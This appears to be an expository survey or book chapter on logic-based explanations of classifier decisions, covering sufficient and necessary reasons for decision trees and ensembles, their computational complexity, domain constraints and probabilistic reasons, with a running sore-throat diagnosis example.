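In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) produce similar explanations by a different method. They start with one simple sufficient reason and widen its findings one at a time, keeping each new value only if the diagnosis is still guaranteed. Because they start from a minimal set of features, they don't need the second requirement for general sufficient reasons. In their tests on random forests for 38 datasets, the method widened explanations in all but three datasets and took about seven seconds on average. They also widen necessary reasons and preserve a hitting-set relationship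 between the two kinds, but their necessary reasons guarantee only that *some* change to the listed values will change the diagnosis.

The explanation we get depends on which range we widen first. If we start with the 42-year-old's BMI, it can go down to 25, but the age then has to stay at 40 or over. If we start with the age, it can go down to 18, but the BMI then has to stay at 27 or more. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) addresses this trade-off for neural networks and support vector machines. Initially limiting how far some ranges could grow produced explanations that covered up to 73% more cases than widening each range fully in turn, but it took about 56% more computing time.

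*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* by Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) recommends the most general explanation for a person who gets only one, because it applies most broadly and is most likely to seem sensible. For the 42-year-old, the choice depends on how one measures breadth. {18 or over, BMI at least 27} covers four combinations of intervals and {40 or over, BMI at least 25} covers three, but the second could cover more people in a clinic with mostly older patients.

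### What the lists leave out

The simple sufficient reasons, taken together, are equivalent to the complete reason, and so are the simple necessary reasons. But the general sufficient reasons together may cover fewer cases than the general reason, and the general necessary reasons together may cover more.

The BMI example shows the second problem. A 30-year-old with a BMI of 26 meets both general necessary reasons, "18 or over" and "BMI at least 25", but gets a no. The general reason also requires "40 or over OR BMI at least 27". This requirement is not listed as a general necessary reason because it uses both age and BMI, while each listed reason uses only one of them.

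So the list misses a way to change the decision. If the 42-year-old were 30 and had a BMI of 26, the answer would be no, although neither change would be enough alone. The definition excludes this combination because a larger change to just one feature, to an age under 18 or a BMI under 25, would also be enough. But changing fewer features doesn't always make the overall change smaller.

For the first problem, Ji and Darwiche use three features, X, Y and Z. An instance is in the class if X and Y are both 1, or if Z is 1 and X and Y are each 1 or 2. For the instance where all three are 1, the only general sufficient reason is {X = 1, Y = 1}. The instance X = 2, Y = 2, Z = 1 satisfies the general reason but not this sufficient reason.

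If the discarded requirements were kept, the guarantee that comes with general necessary reasons would no longer hold. Ji and Darwiche construct a class in which one such requirement is "X = 1 OR Y = 1 OR Z = 1". In an instance where all three are 1, changing all three to any other values leaves the decision the same.

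## How much can a decision tree explain, and at what cost?

So far, every reason has taken only a few steps to find by hand, because the sore-throat tree has six leaves. Trees learned from real data can have thousands of leaves. Some questions about their decisions are still quick to answer, but others can take too long for any computer to answer in practice.

A task takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The input here is the tree and the list of features. Doubling its size might then make the task take four or eight times as long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard task, and most computer scientists believe none exists. On the worst inputs, a few extra features can double the running time of the known methods.

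| What we want to know | Cost for a decision tree | Answer for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain findings guarantee the diagnosis? | polynomial | "no cough" alone doesn't |
| One sufficient reason | polynomial | {no cough, swollen glands} |
| All necessary reasons | polynomial | {no cough}; {swollen glands, white patches} |
| The smallest change that alters the diagnosis | polynomial | one finding, "no cough" |
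| All necessary and relevant features | polynomial | necessary: no cough; relevant: no cough, swollen glands, white patches |
| A shortest sufficient reason | NP-hard | either of her two |
| All sufficient reasons | can be exponentially many | {no cough, swollen glands}; {no cough, white patches} |
| How many sufficient reasons contain a given finding? | #P-complete | swollen glands: one |

(#P-complete problems are the hardest of the counting problems that go with NP, and are probably harder still.)

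The greedy algorithm finds one sufficient reason, and the leaf-by-leaf method finds all the necessary ones. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for finding the smallest change that works upwards from the leaves. Leaves with the patient's diagnosis get infinity and other leaves get 0. Each node then gets either the number on the branch that the patient follows or the number on the other branch plus 1, whichever is smaller. In Ana's case both fever nodes get 0, the white-patches node gets 1 and the glands node gets 2. The root gets 1, because a cough would be enough to change her diagnosis.

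A feature is necessary if it occurs in every sufficient reason, and relevant if it occurs in at least one. Audemard and colleagues proved that a program can find all the features of both kinds in polynomial time, even if there are too many sufficient reasons to list. The program can identify them from the necessary reasons, because a necessary feature forms a necessary reason by itself and a relevant feature belongs to at least one necessary reason.

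These two lists also show how well a single sufficient reason represents the others. If the reason contains few features that aren't necessary and leaves out few relevant ones, no other reason can be very different from it. Ana's reason {no cough, swollen glands} leaves out one relevant feature, her white patches.

### Why "Why not?" is easier than "Why?"

Each leaf with another diagnosis supplies at most one necessary reason, so there can't be more answers to "Why not?" than there are leaves in the tree. A sufficient reason has to block all of those leaves at once. Often any of several findings would block a given leaf, so the number of possible combinations multiplies across the leaves.

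Suppose a tree decides who is fit for surgery using ten main tests, each with one backup test. It checks a patient's main tests in order and clears her if she passes all ten. If she fails one, it stops there and clears her only if she passes the backup. This tree has 20 tests and 21 leaves. For a patient with good results on all 20, the necessary reasons are the ten pairs of a main test and its backup. A sufficient reason consists of one result from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. With 30 pairs, the tree would have only 61 leaves but more than a billion sufficient reasons for such a patient.

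Each of the 1,024 reasons contains ten findings, so asking only for the shortest ones doesn't reduce the number. Audemard and colleagues proved that a tree with n features and only 2n + 1 nodes can have exponentially many shortest reasons for one decision. They also describe trees in which *every* instance has exponentially many sufficient reasons even though the paths are short. Such a tree with 127 features needs only seven tests on each path.

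Finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard because a fast method for doing so would also solve the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Suppose a museum has corridors that meet at junctions, and a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that meets there. The vertex cover problem is to find the smallest set of guards who can watch all the corridors. For any such museum, we can build a small tree and a patient whose findings correspond to the junctions and whose necessary reasons correspond to the corridors. The tree tests the junctions in turn, and if the patient lacks a finding, the tree returns yes only if she has the findings for all the neighbouring junctions that it hasn't tested yet. A sufficient reason then corresponds to a set of guards who watch every corridor, none of whom can be removed without leaving a corridor unwatched, and a shortest reason corresponds to a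 smallest set of guards. Barceló and colleagues' original proof uses a different graph problem, but *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) uses vertex covers to show that counting reasons is hard.

In the museum example, the greedy algorithm can also keep far more guards than necessary. If twenty corridors lead out from one central junction, a single guard at the junction can watch them all. Twenty guards, one at the far end of each corridor, can do the same, and removing any of them would leave a corridor unwatched. If the greedy algorithm happens to drop the central guard first, it returns the other twenty.

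Reasons that have to hold only for most patients are even harder to compute. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that even finding a minimal reason of this kind is hard. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) shows that approximation is hard too. No polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish cases where a few findings make the decision almost certain from cases where even a small chance of the same decision requires nearly all the findings. This result relies on an assumption slightly stronger than the usual one that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

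### How many reasons real trees have

These worst cases are artificial, so Audemard and colleagues measured what happens with real data. They built ten trees for each of 90 public datasets, using a standard version of CART with no depth limit. They trained each tree on nine tenths of the data, then explained its decisions on up to 100 cases from the remaining tenth. The table shows five of the 12 datasets for which they list detailed results. All figures are medians except the number of nodes, which is an average.

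| Dataset | Nodes | Findings in one sufficient reason | Necessary features | Relevant features | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas (rearrest) | 1,230 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| recidivism | 13,829 | 14 | 6 | 60 | 10,387 | 54 |
| spambase (spam email) | 536 | 15 | 9 | 68 | 15,712 | 50 |
| mnist38 (handwritten 3s and 8s) | 507 | 19 | 8 | 93.5 | 14,849,376 | 62 |
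| lending loan | 2,610 | 16 | 8 | 226 | 459,258,918,095,775 | 157 |

The decision on one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. Reading them all at one per second would take about 15,000 years. Some involve very different pixels from others, so a program that returns just one reason shows little about the rest.

The size of a tree poorly predicts how many sufficient reasons its decisions have. The recidivism trees are about 27 times as large as the mnist38 trees, but a typical recidivism decision has far fewer sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues attribute the enormous counts to the gap between the numbers of necessary and relevant features. When dozens of features are relevant but few are necessary, the relevant ones can combine into sufficient reasons in many ways.

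Necessary reasons, which answer "Why not?", were both few and short. Across the 12 datasets, their median length ranged from two to four findings, compared with six to 22 for sufficient reasons.

To find a shortest sufficient reason, the researchers used a Partial MaxSAT solver, which satisfies a set of required conditions and as many optional ones as possible. Here, the solver leaves out as many findings as it can while keeping at least one from every set that blocks a leaf with another class. The median reason was the same length with this method as with the greedy algorithm in 11 of the 12 datasets, and in the recidivism data it had 13 findings instead of 14. So although the greedy algorithm can in theory return a reason much longer than the shortest one, a clinic would lose little by using it.

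The counts in the table also come from trees that few people would want to use. The recidivism trees averaged almost 14,000 nodes and were right only 63% of the time. In *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, the trees had at most six tests per path, and two programs listed all the sufficient reasons for every test case in under 100 seconds each. Listing every reason is usually feasible for a tree small enough to read.

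Darwiche and Ji tried harder cases, mostly from datasets with more than 100 features, because many smaller ones had turned out to be very easy. They used ten trees and five decision graphs, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. In total they explained 13,963 decisions, with a limit of 60 seconds for each task:

| Task | Decisions on which time ran out |
|---|---|
| List all sufficient reasons | 2,222 |
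| List all shortest sufficient reasons | 37 |
| List all necessary reasons | 19 |
| List all shortest necessary reasons | 0 |

Listing the necessary reasons, which answer "Why not?", never took too long on a tree, as all 19 failures were on decision graphs. To find the shortest sufficient reasons, Darwiche and Ji's algorithm looks for reasons with no findings, then one, then two, and stops at the first length for which it finds any. It therefore never builds the longer reasons, which are usually the great majority. On a 6,681-node tree that sorts pictures of clothing, listing all the sufficient reasons took too long for 657 of 1,000 decisions, but listing only the shortest took too long for eight.

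### How often a finding occurs in the reasons

If there are millions of reasons, a summary may be more useful than a list. Audemard and colleagues define the explanatory importance of a finding as the share of sufficient reasons that contain it:

importance of a finding = (number of sufficient reasons that contain it) / (number of all sufficient reasons)

For Ana, "no cough" has an importance of 1, swollen glands and white patches have 1/2 each, and fever has 0. Necessary features always have an importance of 1, and irrelevant features always have 0.

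Explanatory importance applies to a single decision, while the usual measures of feature importance describe the whole model. For example, fever matters a great deal in the sore-throat tree, but not for Ana's diagnosis.

The researchers compute the shares without listing the reasons. They translate the task into a logical formula with exactly one solution for each sufficient reason. A program called D4 then converts the formula into a circuit from which it can count the solutions directly. The circuit can be enormous in the worst case, but the method worked for every case in 87 of the 90 datasets, with a median time of at most a second. In the other three datasets, it reached the 100-second limit for 689 of 3,000 cases.

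Audemard and colleagues shaded each pixel in an image of a digit by its importance. The tree's decision on that image had 19,115,685 sufficient reasons. Only six pixels were necessary, and 94 were relevant. A picture like this shows much more about the decision than any one sufficient reason does.

But explanatory importance counts short and long reasons equally, which can be misleading. Suppose the surgery tree first checks whether the patient is under 30 and, if so, clears her without any tests. A 25-year-old with good results on all 20 tests then has 1,025 sufficient reasons: her age by itself, and the 1,024 combinations of test results. The importance of her age is 1/1,025 and that of each test result is about 1/2, even though her age is the only one of these that was enough by itself for the decision.

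### Forests and boosted trees

Many applications combine trees because a combination is usually more accurate than a single tree. In a random forest, each tree votes for a class, while in a boosted ensemble, each tree contributes a score and the total determines the class. The outcome depends on the combination of leaves that a patient reaches, so checking whether some findings guarantee it can no longer be done one leaf at a time. Two trees with 16 leaves each allow up to 256 combinations, and a hundred such trees allow up to 16¹⁰⁰, a number with 121 digits. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that the number of trees is the obstacle and that the problem becomes tractable if there are only a few.

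Ji and Darwiche deal with the combinations once, in advance, by converting a forest into class formulas. They use a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts any list in order. Each input is one tree's formula for a class, which is true if that tree votes for the class. Each comparison takes two formulas and returns their OR, followed by their AND. If exactly one is true, the OR is true and the AND is false, so the true one moves to the front. After all the comparisons, the true formulas come first. With eight trees, the fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees vote for the class. A further step turns the result into decision graphs, from which a program can read off complete reasons as it would from a tree.

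Ji and Darwiche tested this on 19 datasets, with forests of 9 to 100 trees and at most four tests per path. Preparing the formula for one class took between half a second and 53 minutes on average, depending on the dataset. After that, listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision took less than ten seconds on average for every dataset but one.

In these forests, unlike in single trees, decisions had more necessary reasons than sufficient ones, on average, in 18 of the 19 datasets. The number of leaves limits the number of necessary reasons in a single tree, but not in a forest. The decisions were also fragile. In every dataset, changing fewer than two features was enough, on average, to change the class.

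The other approach is to give the ensemble to a general-purpose solver and use it to compute one explanation at a time. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how this works for boosted trees. Each path through a tree becomes a rule that gives the score the tree contributes if the patient fits that path, and the solver works with all the rules together. The paper notes that the guarantee covers only the predicted class, so the model's confidence could still fall sharply if the other findings changed.

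*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* compares two tools of this kind on 20 datasets. PyXAI, based on work by Audemard and colleagues, uses SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true. The other tool uses answer set programming, in which one writes rules for what counts as an explanation and a solver finds everything that fits them. Each ensemble had 100 trees. The table shows how often each tool finished within 100 seconds.

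| Task | PyXAI | Answer set programming |
|---|---|---|
| One or all sufficient reasons, single tree | 100% | 100% |
| One or all necessary reasons, single tree | 100% | 100% |
| One sufficient reason, random forest | 100% | 57.7% |
| One necessary reason, random forest | 60.8% | 100% |
| All necessary reasons, random forest | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| One tree-specific reason, boosted trees | 100% | 20.8% |

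A tree-specific reason is a shortcut for explaining boosted trees. To test one, we take the worst possible score from each tree separately and check whether the total would still give the same class. It may be impossible for a patient to get the worst score from every tree at once, so a tree-specific reason can include findings that it doesn't need, but it still guarantees the class.

Neither tool was better at everything. The answer set program's main weakness was its memory use, because it has to write out every possible combination of its rules before it starts solving. Its advantage is that a user can add a preference or a new type of explanation by changing a few lines.

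Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, take this idea further with a query language for explanations, similar to the languages used to search databases. Users can ask for sufficient reasons, necessary reasons, shortest reasons or relevant features in the same notation, without a separate algorithm for each. An earlier language, FOIL, could not express a request for a shortest reason, and some of its questions were extremely hard to answer even for decision trees. The new language restricts what users can write so that the number of SAT solver calls needed to answer a given yes-or-no question does not depend on the size of the tree. Each call can still be slow, but SAT solvers work well on trees of moderate size.

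### Other kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues compare decision trees with perceptrons and neural networks. A perceptron is a linear model that adds a weight for each finding and outputs yes if the total is high enough.

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these findings guarantee the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
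| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k findings? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many instances with these findings get a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are about equally hard. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder, because it would remain difficult even with a helper that could solve any NP problem instantly.

The perceptron is better than the tree for computing shortest reasons because each finding contributes a fixed amount to the total. A program can rank the findings by how strongly they support the decision and keep the strongest until they guarantee it. The tree is better for counting because its paths never overlap. For example, eight possible instances in the sore-throat tree have no cough. Four of these have swollen glands, and another two have white patches without swollen glands, so six of the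 eight get a strep diagnosis.

Models that look simple can be harder to explain than trees. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each patient the most common diagnosis among the most similar past cases. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) shows that, with yes-or-no features, the shortest-reason question is NP-complete if the classifier uses only the most similar case and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it uses any odd number of cases from three up. As of late 2026, computing exact reasons of this kind remains impractical for the neural networks behind chatbots, which have billions of parameters.

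### Does easy to compute mean easy to interpret?

Barceló and colleagues propose using these results to define interpretability. They call one kind of model more interpretable than another on a given question if the question is in a lower complexity class for the first kind. This definition is precise enough for proofs, and the conclusions mostly match common opinion. Trees are more interpretable than neural networks on all four questions in the table, and perceptrons are more interpretable than neural networks on three of them. Under a further assumption, networks with six layers are more interpretable than networks with 36.

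The definition also reflects a practical need. A patient can't be given the reason for a decision if no computer can find it in a reasonable time, however clear that reason would be. An auditor who wants exact reasons for 10,000 decisions needs fast algorithms even more.

But the definition doesn't always rank models as people would. Whether trees or perceptrons are more interpretable depends on the question. A decision list, a series of if-then rules in which the first that fits applies, seems at least as easy to read as a tree. Yet *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) found a stark contrast in favour of trees, though it warns against drawing immediate practical conclusions from such results. The difficulty arises partly because the rules in a list can overlap. To confirm that some findings guarantee a diagnosis, a program may have to consider interactions among many rules, whereas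 in a tree it can check one leaf at a time.

Complexity classes also describe the worst case, which may be rare. Finding one shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard, but when Audemard and colleagues searched for *all* the shortest ones, the median time was more than a second on only two datasets.

A more basic problem is that computation time depends on the model's size, and a tree may have to be huge to represent a rule that another model represents compactly. Suppose a hospital admits patients who have at least 50 of 100 warning signs. A perceptron can represent this rule with 100 equal weights and a threshold. In a tree, every path has to test at least 50 signs before the outcome is certain, so each leaf covers at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible instances. The tree therefore needs at least 2⁵⁰ leaves, which is more than a quadrillion. A program could still find a sufficient reason in time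 polynomial in the size of that tree, but the tree would be too large to store.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most other definitions of interpretability refer to what people understand, and they don't present theirs as the right one. By their definition, a recidivism tree with 14,000 nodes is highly interpretable because a program can extract a reason from it almost instantly. But nobody could read the whole tree, and the typical reason still has 14 findings. The complexity results are better evidence of which questions a hospital can promise to answer about its tree than of whether anyone will understand the answers.

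## Do the guarantees hold for real patients?

The reasons so far take account of all sixteen combinations of findings in the sore-throat tree, including any that never occur in a patient. A sufficient reason still holds for real patients, because its guarantee covers every combination, but it may be longer than necessary. Necessary reasons are more vulnerable because they guarantee that a certain change in the findings would lead to another diagnosis, and that change may produce a combination no patient can have.

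Exact reasons also allow no exceptions. If one combination in a thousand breaks the guarantee, the reason needs more conditions to exclude that combination, however rare it is. Researchers have tried to relax both requirements, first by ruling out impossible patients and then by accepting reasons that hold for most patients.

### Ruling out impossible patients

Suppose that white patches never occur with a cough (an invented rule, like the tree). Four of the sixteen instances are then impossible. One is the patient who differs from Ana only in having a cough. {No cough} was a necessary reason for Ana's diagnosis only because the tree would diagnose that patient with flu.

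Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat a classifier as having no defined output for impossible instances. A sufficient reason then has to guarantee the diagnosis only for possible patients. To find such reasons, we replace the class formula with "constraint implies class formula", which is true of every instance that is either impossible or in the class. Any program that finds ordinary sufficient reasons can work on the new formula. For strep, it is

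(cough AND white patches) OR (no cough AND (swollen glands OR white patches)),

which simplifies to

white patches OR (no cough AND swollen glands).

White patches alone are now enough, because they rule out a cough. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) proved in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the hitting-set relationship still holds, so the necessary reasons follow from the sufficient ones.

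| | All 16 instances | Without the 4 impossible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, sufficient | {no cough, swollen glands}; {no cough, white patches} | {no cough, swollen glands}; {white patches} |
| Ana, necessary | {no cough}; {swollen glands, white patches} | {no cough, white patches}; {swollen glands, white patches} |
| Ben, sufficient | {no cough, white patches} | {white patches} |
| Ben, necessary | {no cough}; {white patches} | {white patches} |

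If Ana had a cough, she couldn't have white patches, so both findings have to change together. For Ben, {no cough} is no longer a reason, because losing his white patches is enough by itself to change his diagnosis.

Gorji and Rubin proved that every ordinary sufficient reason contains one that accounts for the constraint, so accounting for the constraint never makes the shortest sufficient reason longer. Yu and colleagues proved the reverse for necessary reasons, showing that each one that accounts for the constraint contains an ordinary one.

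Joining the constraint and the class formula with AND would treat impossible patients as patients with a different diagnosis, so a sufficient reason would have to exclude them. This would change nothing in Ana's case, because the tree already gives all four impossible patients flu or a cold. In other cases, the reasons would get much longer.

### Constraints in real data

Gorji and Rubin's first experiment used 6,945 cases from a trial of patients with head injuries. Their tree predicted whether a patient would recover at least moderately within six months, and it was right for about 76% of the test cases. Six of the eleven features had several categories, which the researchers converted into yes-or-no features. Age, for example, became seven features, one for each age group. The constraint required exactly one feature in each set to be true.

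For one patient, the path had five conditions and the only ordinary sufficient reason had four: having a certain motor score, having a certain pupil category, not being in age group 6, and not being in age group 7. With the constraint, there was also a reason with three conditions, which replaced the last two with being in age group 1.

The researchers then compared the shortest reasons for all the instances where these had more than two findings, about 5% of the total:

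| Findings in the shortest reason | Ignoring the constraint | Using the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

The constraint clearly helped in these cases, but the reasons in the other 95% of instances had only one or two findings, so there was little to shorten.

Yu and colleagues tested constraints on a larger scale, with decision lists, boosted trees and neural networks. They extracted the constraints automatically from the data, as if-then rules such as "if the relationship is 'husband', the marital status is 'married'". The averages below are for decision lists.

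| Dataset | Shortest sufficient reason, before → after | Shortest necessary reason, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 |
| compas (rearrest) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 1.01 → 1.15 |
| lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.00 → 1.41 |
| recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 1.00 → 1.23 |

In a few cases, the shortest necessary reason grew from one finding to 14 or 15. Many of the original one-finding answers describe people who don't exist. In one example, a classifier predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". Changing only his marital status to "married" would change the prediction, but the data contain no married men who are "not in family", so both findings have to change.

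The choice of constraints also affects how other explanation methods perform. Anchor, a program that looks for sufficient conditions by sampling similar cases, produced a true guarantee for only 24% of the decision-list predictions when every combination counted, but for 74% when the impossible combinations were excluded. Many of the counterexamples to its explanations were cases that the extracted rules forbid.

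### True but unhelpful reasons

Constraints can also produce reasons that are correct but explain little. Gorji and Rubin's second experiment used a tree that decides whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. After they added the rules of play as a constraint, one sufficient reason for a win by X included no Xs, only three particular empty squares and an O in the bottom right corner. The empty squares block every line through that corner, and O hasn't had enough moves to complete a line elsewhere, so if the game is over, X must have won. A player who asked why the tree output a win would probably prefer to be told that X had filled the top row.

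Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call some reasons of this kind superfluous. Suppose a classifier uses only whether a patient is a woman. Every pregnant patient in its data is a woman, so "pregnant" guarantees the output and counts as a sufficient reason, even though the classifier doesn't use pregnancy. There can be exponentially many such reasons.

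To fix this, they compare which possible patients each reason covers. If one reason covers all the patients another covers, and more, they discard the narrower one. "Woman" covers all pregnant patients and more, so only "woman" remains. In the sore-throat example, both of Ana's new reasons remain because each covers patients the other doesn't.

This rule favours reasons that apply more widely over shorter ones. It would discard the three-condition reason in the head-injury example, because everyone in age group 1 is also outside groups 6 and 7. Gorji and Rubin report both reasons and see no basis for choosing between them without knowing the user's preference. The coverage rule also makes the computation harder, because a program has to compare each candidate reason with every possible alternative.

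Even without that rule, constraints can make sufficient reasons hard to compute. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) shows that with arbitrary constraints, finding a single sufficient reason is NP-hard even if the tree has only one test. This is because it can be hard to tell whether the constraints allow any patient with a given set of findings.

Many common constraints involve only two conditions, such as "never both a cough and white patches". If all the constraints are like this, the tasks that were easy for a tree remain easy. Constraints between thresholds are also of this type. Suppose a tree for loan applications tests whether income is at least $30,000 and whether it is at least $40,000. A program that treats these as separate features could tell an applicant who earns $20,000 to change only the second answer, which would mean earning at least $40,000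 but less than $30,000. The constraint "at least $40,000 implies at least $30,000" prevents this. But a requirement that one of three or more categories must apply involves more than two conditions, and a decision can then have exponentially many necessary reasons.

### When a constraint is wrong

A medical constraint can be false even when the program encodes its data correctly, unlike a constraint such as "exactly one age group", which follows from the encoding. Suppose the clinic tells Ana that white patches alone guarantee a strep diagnosis, and the next patient has white patches and a cough. The tree diagnoses flu or a cold, so the guarantee fails. Adding a false constraint can make sufficient reasons wrong, and it also hides real ways to change the diagnosis, like {no cough} for Ana. Leaving out a true constraint makes sufficient reasons longer.

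Gorji and Rubin assume that no case violates the constraints, but this isn't guaranteed when the constraints are learned from data. Yu and colleagues extracted only rules with no exceptions in the training data, and on average these rules were about 99% accurate on new data. With about 2,000 rules per dataset, though, a new patient could easily break one.

They also give a method for finding which rules an explanation relies on. The program first checks whether the explanation holds without any rules. If it doesn't, the program removes the rules one at a time and restores any that the explanation needs. Ana's reason {white patches} relies on the rule about coughs, while {no cough, swollen glands} relies on no rule. If the clinic prints the rule next to the reason, a doctor who has seen a coughing patient with white patches will know not to trust that reason.

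A more extreme approach requires a guarantee only for the cases in a dataset. Cooper and Amgoud point out that this amounts to declaring every other combination impossible. The approach is fast and works for any classifier, even one whose inner workings are unknown, but reasons for different outcomes can then contradict each other. In their example, a classifier labels a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young with milk, and an eagle as not a mammal because it lays eggs. If the dataset contains no platypus, both reasons meet the requirement, even though a platypus feeds its young with milk and lays eggs.

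### Reasons that hold for most patients

Instead of declaring rare patients impossible, we can allow a reason to fail for some of them. A probabilistic sufficient reason has to guarantee the diagnosis only with a probability of at least δ, a threshold that the user chooses. In the notation used earlier, where κ(x) is the diagnosis for instance x and v is the patient's own instance, a set S of features qualifies if

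Pr[κ(x) = κ(v) | x has the same values as v for all the features in S] ≥ δ.

With δ = 1, this is an ordinary guarantee (as long as every instance has some chance of occurring).

Suppose the findings are independent and each is equally likely to be present or absent. As we saw, six of the eight instances without a cough get a strep diagnosis, so the tree diagnoses strep with probability 3/4 when there is no cough. If the clinic sets δ at 3/4, {no cough} is a sufficient reason for Ana's diagnosis. It is also minimal, because the probability is only 6/16 when no findings are fixed. Her exact reasons have two findings each.

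Adding a finding can weaken a probabilistic guarantee, though it can never break an exact one. {No cough} also gives Ben's diagnosis with probability 3/4, but adding his finding "no swollen glands" lowers the probability to 1/2, since only white patches can then lead to strep.

This undermines the greedy algorithm, which drops one finding at a time and stops when it can't drop any single finding. An example in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* is equivalent to a tree that checks three findings and outputs "yes" if a patient has all three or at most one. Suppose a patient has all three and δ is 5/8. The full list guarantees a "yes". Dropping any one finding lowers the probability of "yes" to 1/2, because the patient could have two findings or three, so the algorithm keeps all three. But dropping all three at once gives a probability of 5/8, because five of the eight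 possible instances get a "yes". The empty set is therefore the only minimal reason, and the algorithm never reaches it.

The paper proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a minimal probabilistic reason for a decision tree, unless P = NP. The main step shows that it is hard even to tell whether some smaller part of a set of findings gives at least as high a probability as the whole set. A fast method for this would also solve the clique problem of finding a large group of people who all know each other. The proof treats the threshold δ as part of the input, and the paper leaves open whether the task is still hard for a fixed threshold, such as 95%. Finding a *shortest* reason, however, is hard for every fixed threshold.

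Two restrictions on the tree help. The first limits how many features each part of the tree shares with the rest, so a program can solve each part almost separately, working up from the leaves and tracking only the shared features. The sore-throat tree is an easy case because no part of it shares more than one feature with the rest.

The second restriction is that each finding must push the decision in only one direction. The strep decision meets this condition because swollen glands, white patches or the absence of a cough can only move the decision towards strep. For such trees, dropping one finding at a time leads to a minimal reason, even though probabilities can still fall when we add a finding, as they did for Ben. The three-finding example does not meet the condition, because adding a second finding changes the decision from "yes" to "no" and adding a third changes it back.

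For other trees, SAT solvers can often find a shortest probabilistic reason in practice. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) studies a weaker alternative, in which a reason only has to be one from which no *single* finding can be removed. In the three-finding example, the full list would meet this requirement.

### One patient or all of them

It is easier to find which features usually determine the tree's output across all patients than to find which findings explain Ana's diagnosis. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call the former global reasons and the latter local reasons. To score a set of features, we calculate, for each patient, the probability that a random patient with the same values for those features gets the same diagnosis, then average over all patients. The set is a global reason if the average is at least δ.

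For the sore-throat tree, again with independent and equally likely findings, the averages are:

| Features held fixed | Average probability of the same diagnosis |
|---|---|
| none | 0.34 |
| cough | 0.55 |
| cough, swollen glands | 0.59 |
| cough, fever | 0.81 |
| cough, fever, swollen glands | 0.88 |
| all four | 1 |

Fixing another feature never lowers the average probability. This average equals 1 minus the average Gini impurity of the groups we get by sorting patients on the fixed features, and splitting groups further can't increase their average impurity. For example, fixing the glands feature as well as the cough feature lowers the probability for Ben but raises it to 1 for patients with swollen glands and no cough, and the gains outweigh the losses.

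The greedy algorithm therefore works again. With δ at 0.8, it can drop white patches and then swollen glands, but it has to keep cough and fever. Bassan and colleagues proved that a program can find a minimal global reason for a tree in polynomial time whenever it can calculate the averages in polynomial time, which it can if the features are independent. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a program can also find minimal global reasons for neural networks and tree ensembles in polynomial time, although local reasons for these models remain hard to find.

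But the global reason doesn't answer Ana's question. It includes fever, which has no effect on whether the tree outputs strep, and omits both swollen glands and white patches. Fever is in the global reason because it separates flu from colds, and ten of the sixteen instances have one of those diagnoses. The global reason is easier to compute and useful for describing the tree, but it can't replace an explanation of one patient's diagnosis.

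### Where the probabilities come from

An exact reason depends only on the tree and on which patients are possible, but a probabilistic reason also depends on how common each kind of patient is. {No cough} gives strep with probability 3/4 because we assumed that swollen glands and white patches each occur in half of all patients, independently of each other. If they were still independent but each occurred in one in ten patients without a cough, the probability would be 19%. If each occurred in half of those patients but they always occurred together, it would be 50%.

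A more extreme example is the hospital tree that sends a patient home only if she has none of ten warning signs. Suppose a patient has none and δ is 90%. If each sign is equally likely to be present or absent, her reason has to list all ten absences, because leaving out even one lowers the probability of being sent home to 1/2. If each sign independently occurs in 1% of patients, the tree sends 90.4% of all patients home. The empty set is then a sufficient reason, so the explanation for sending her home doesn't mention any of her signs, only that the tree sends almost everyone home.

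The hardness proofs for trees use independent, equally likely findings, so allowing more realistic distributions doesn't make the problem easy in general. One practical alternative is to estimate the probabilities from patient records, which also capture how findings occur together. But longer reasons match fewer records. If Ana is the only patient on file with a certain pair of findings, the estimated probability of her diagnosis given that pair is 100%, based on her record alone.

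### What a clinician loses

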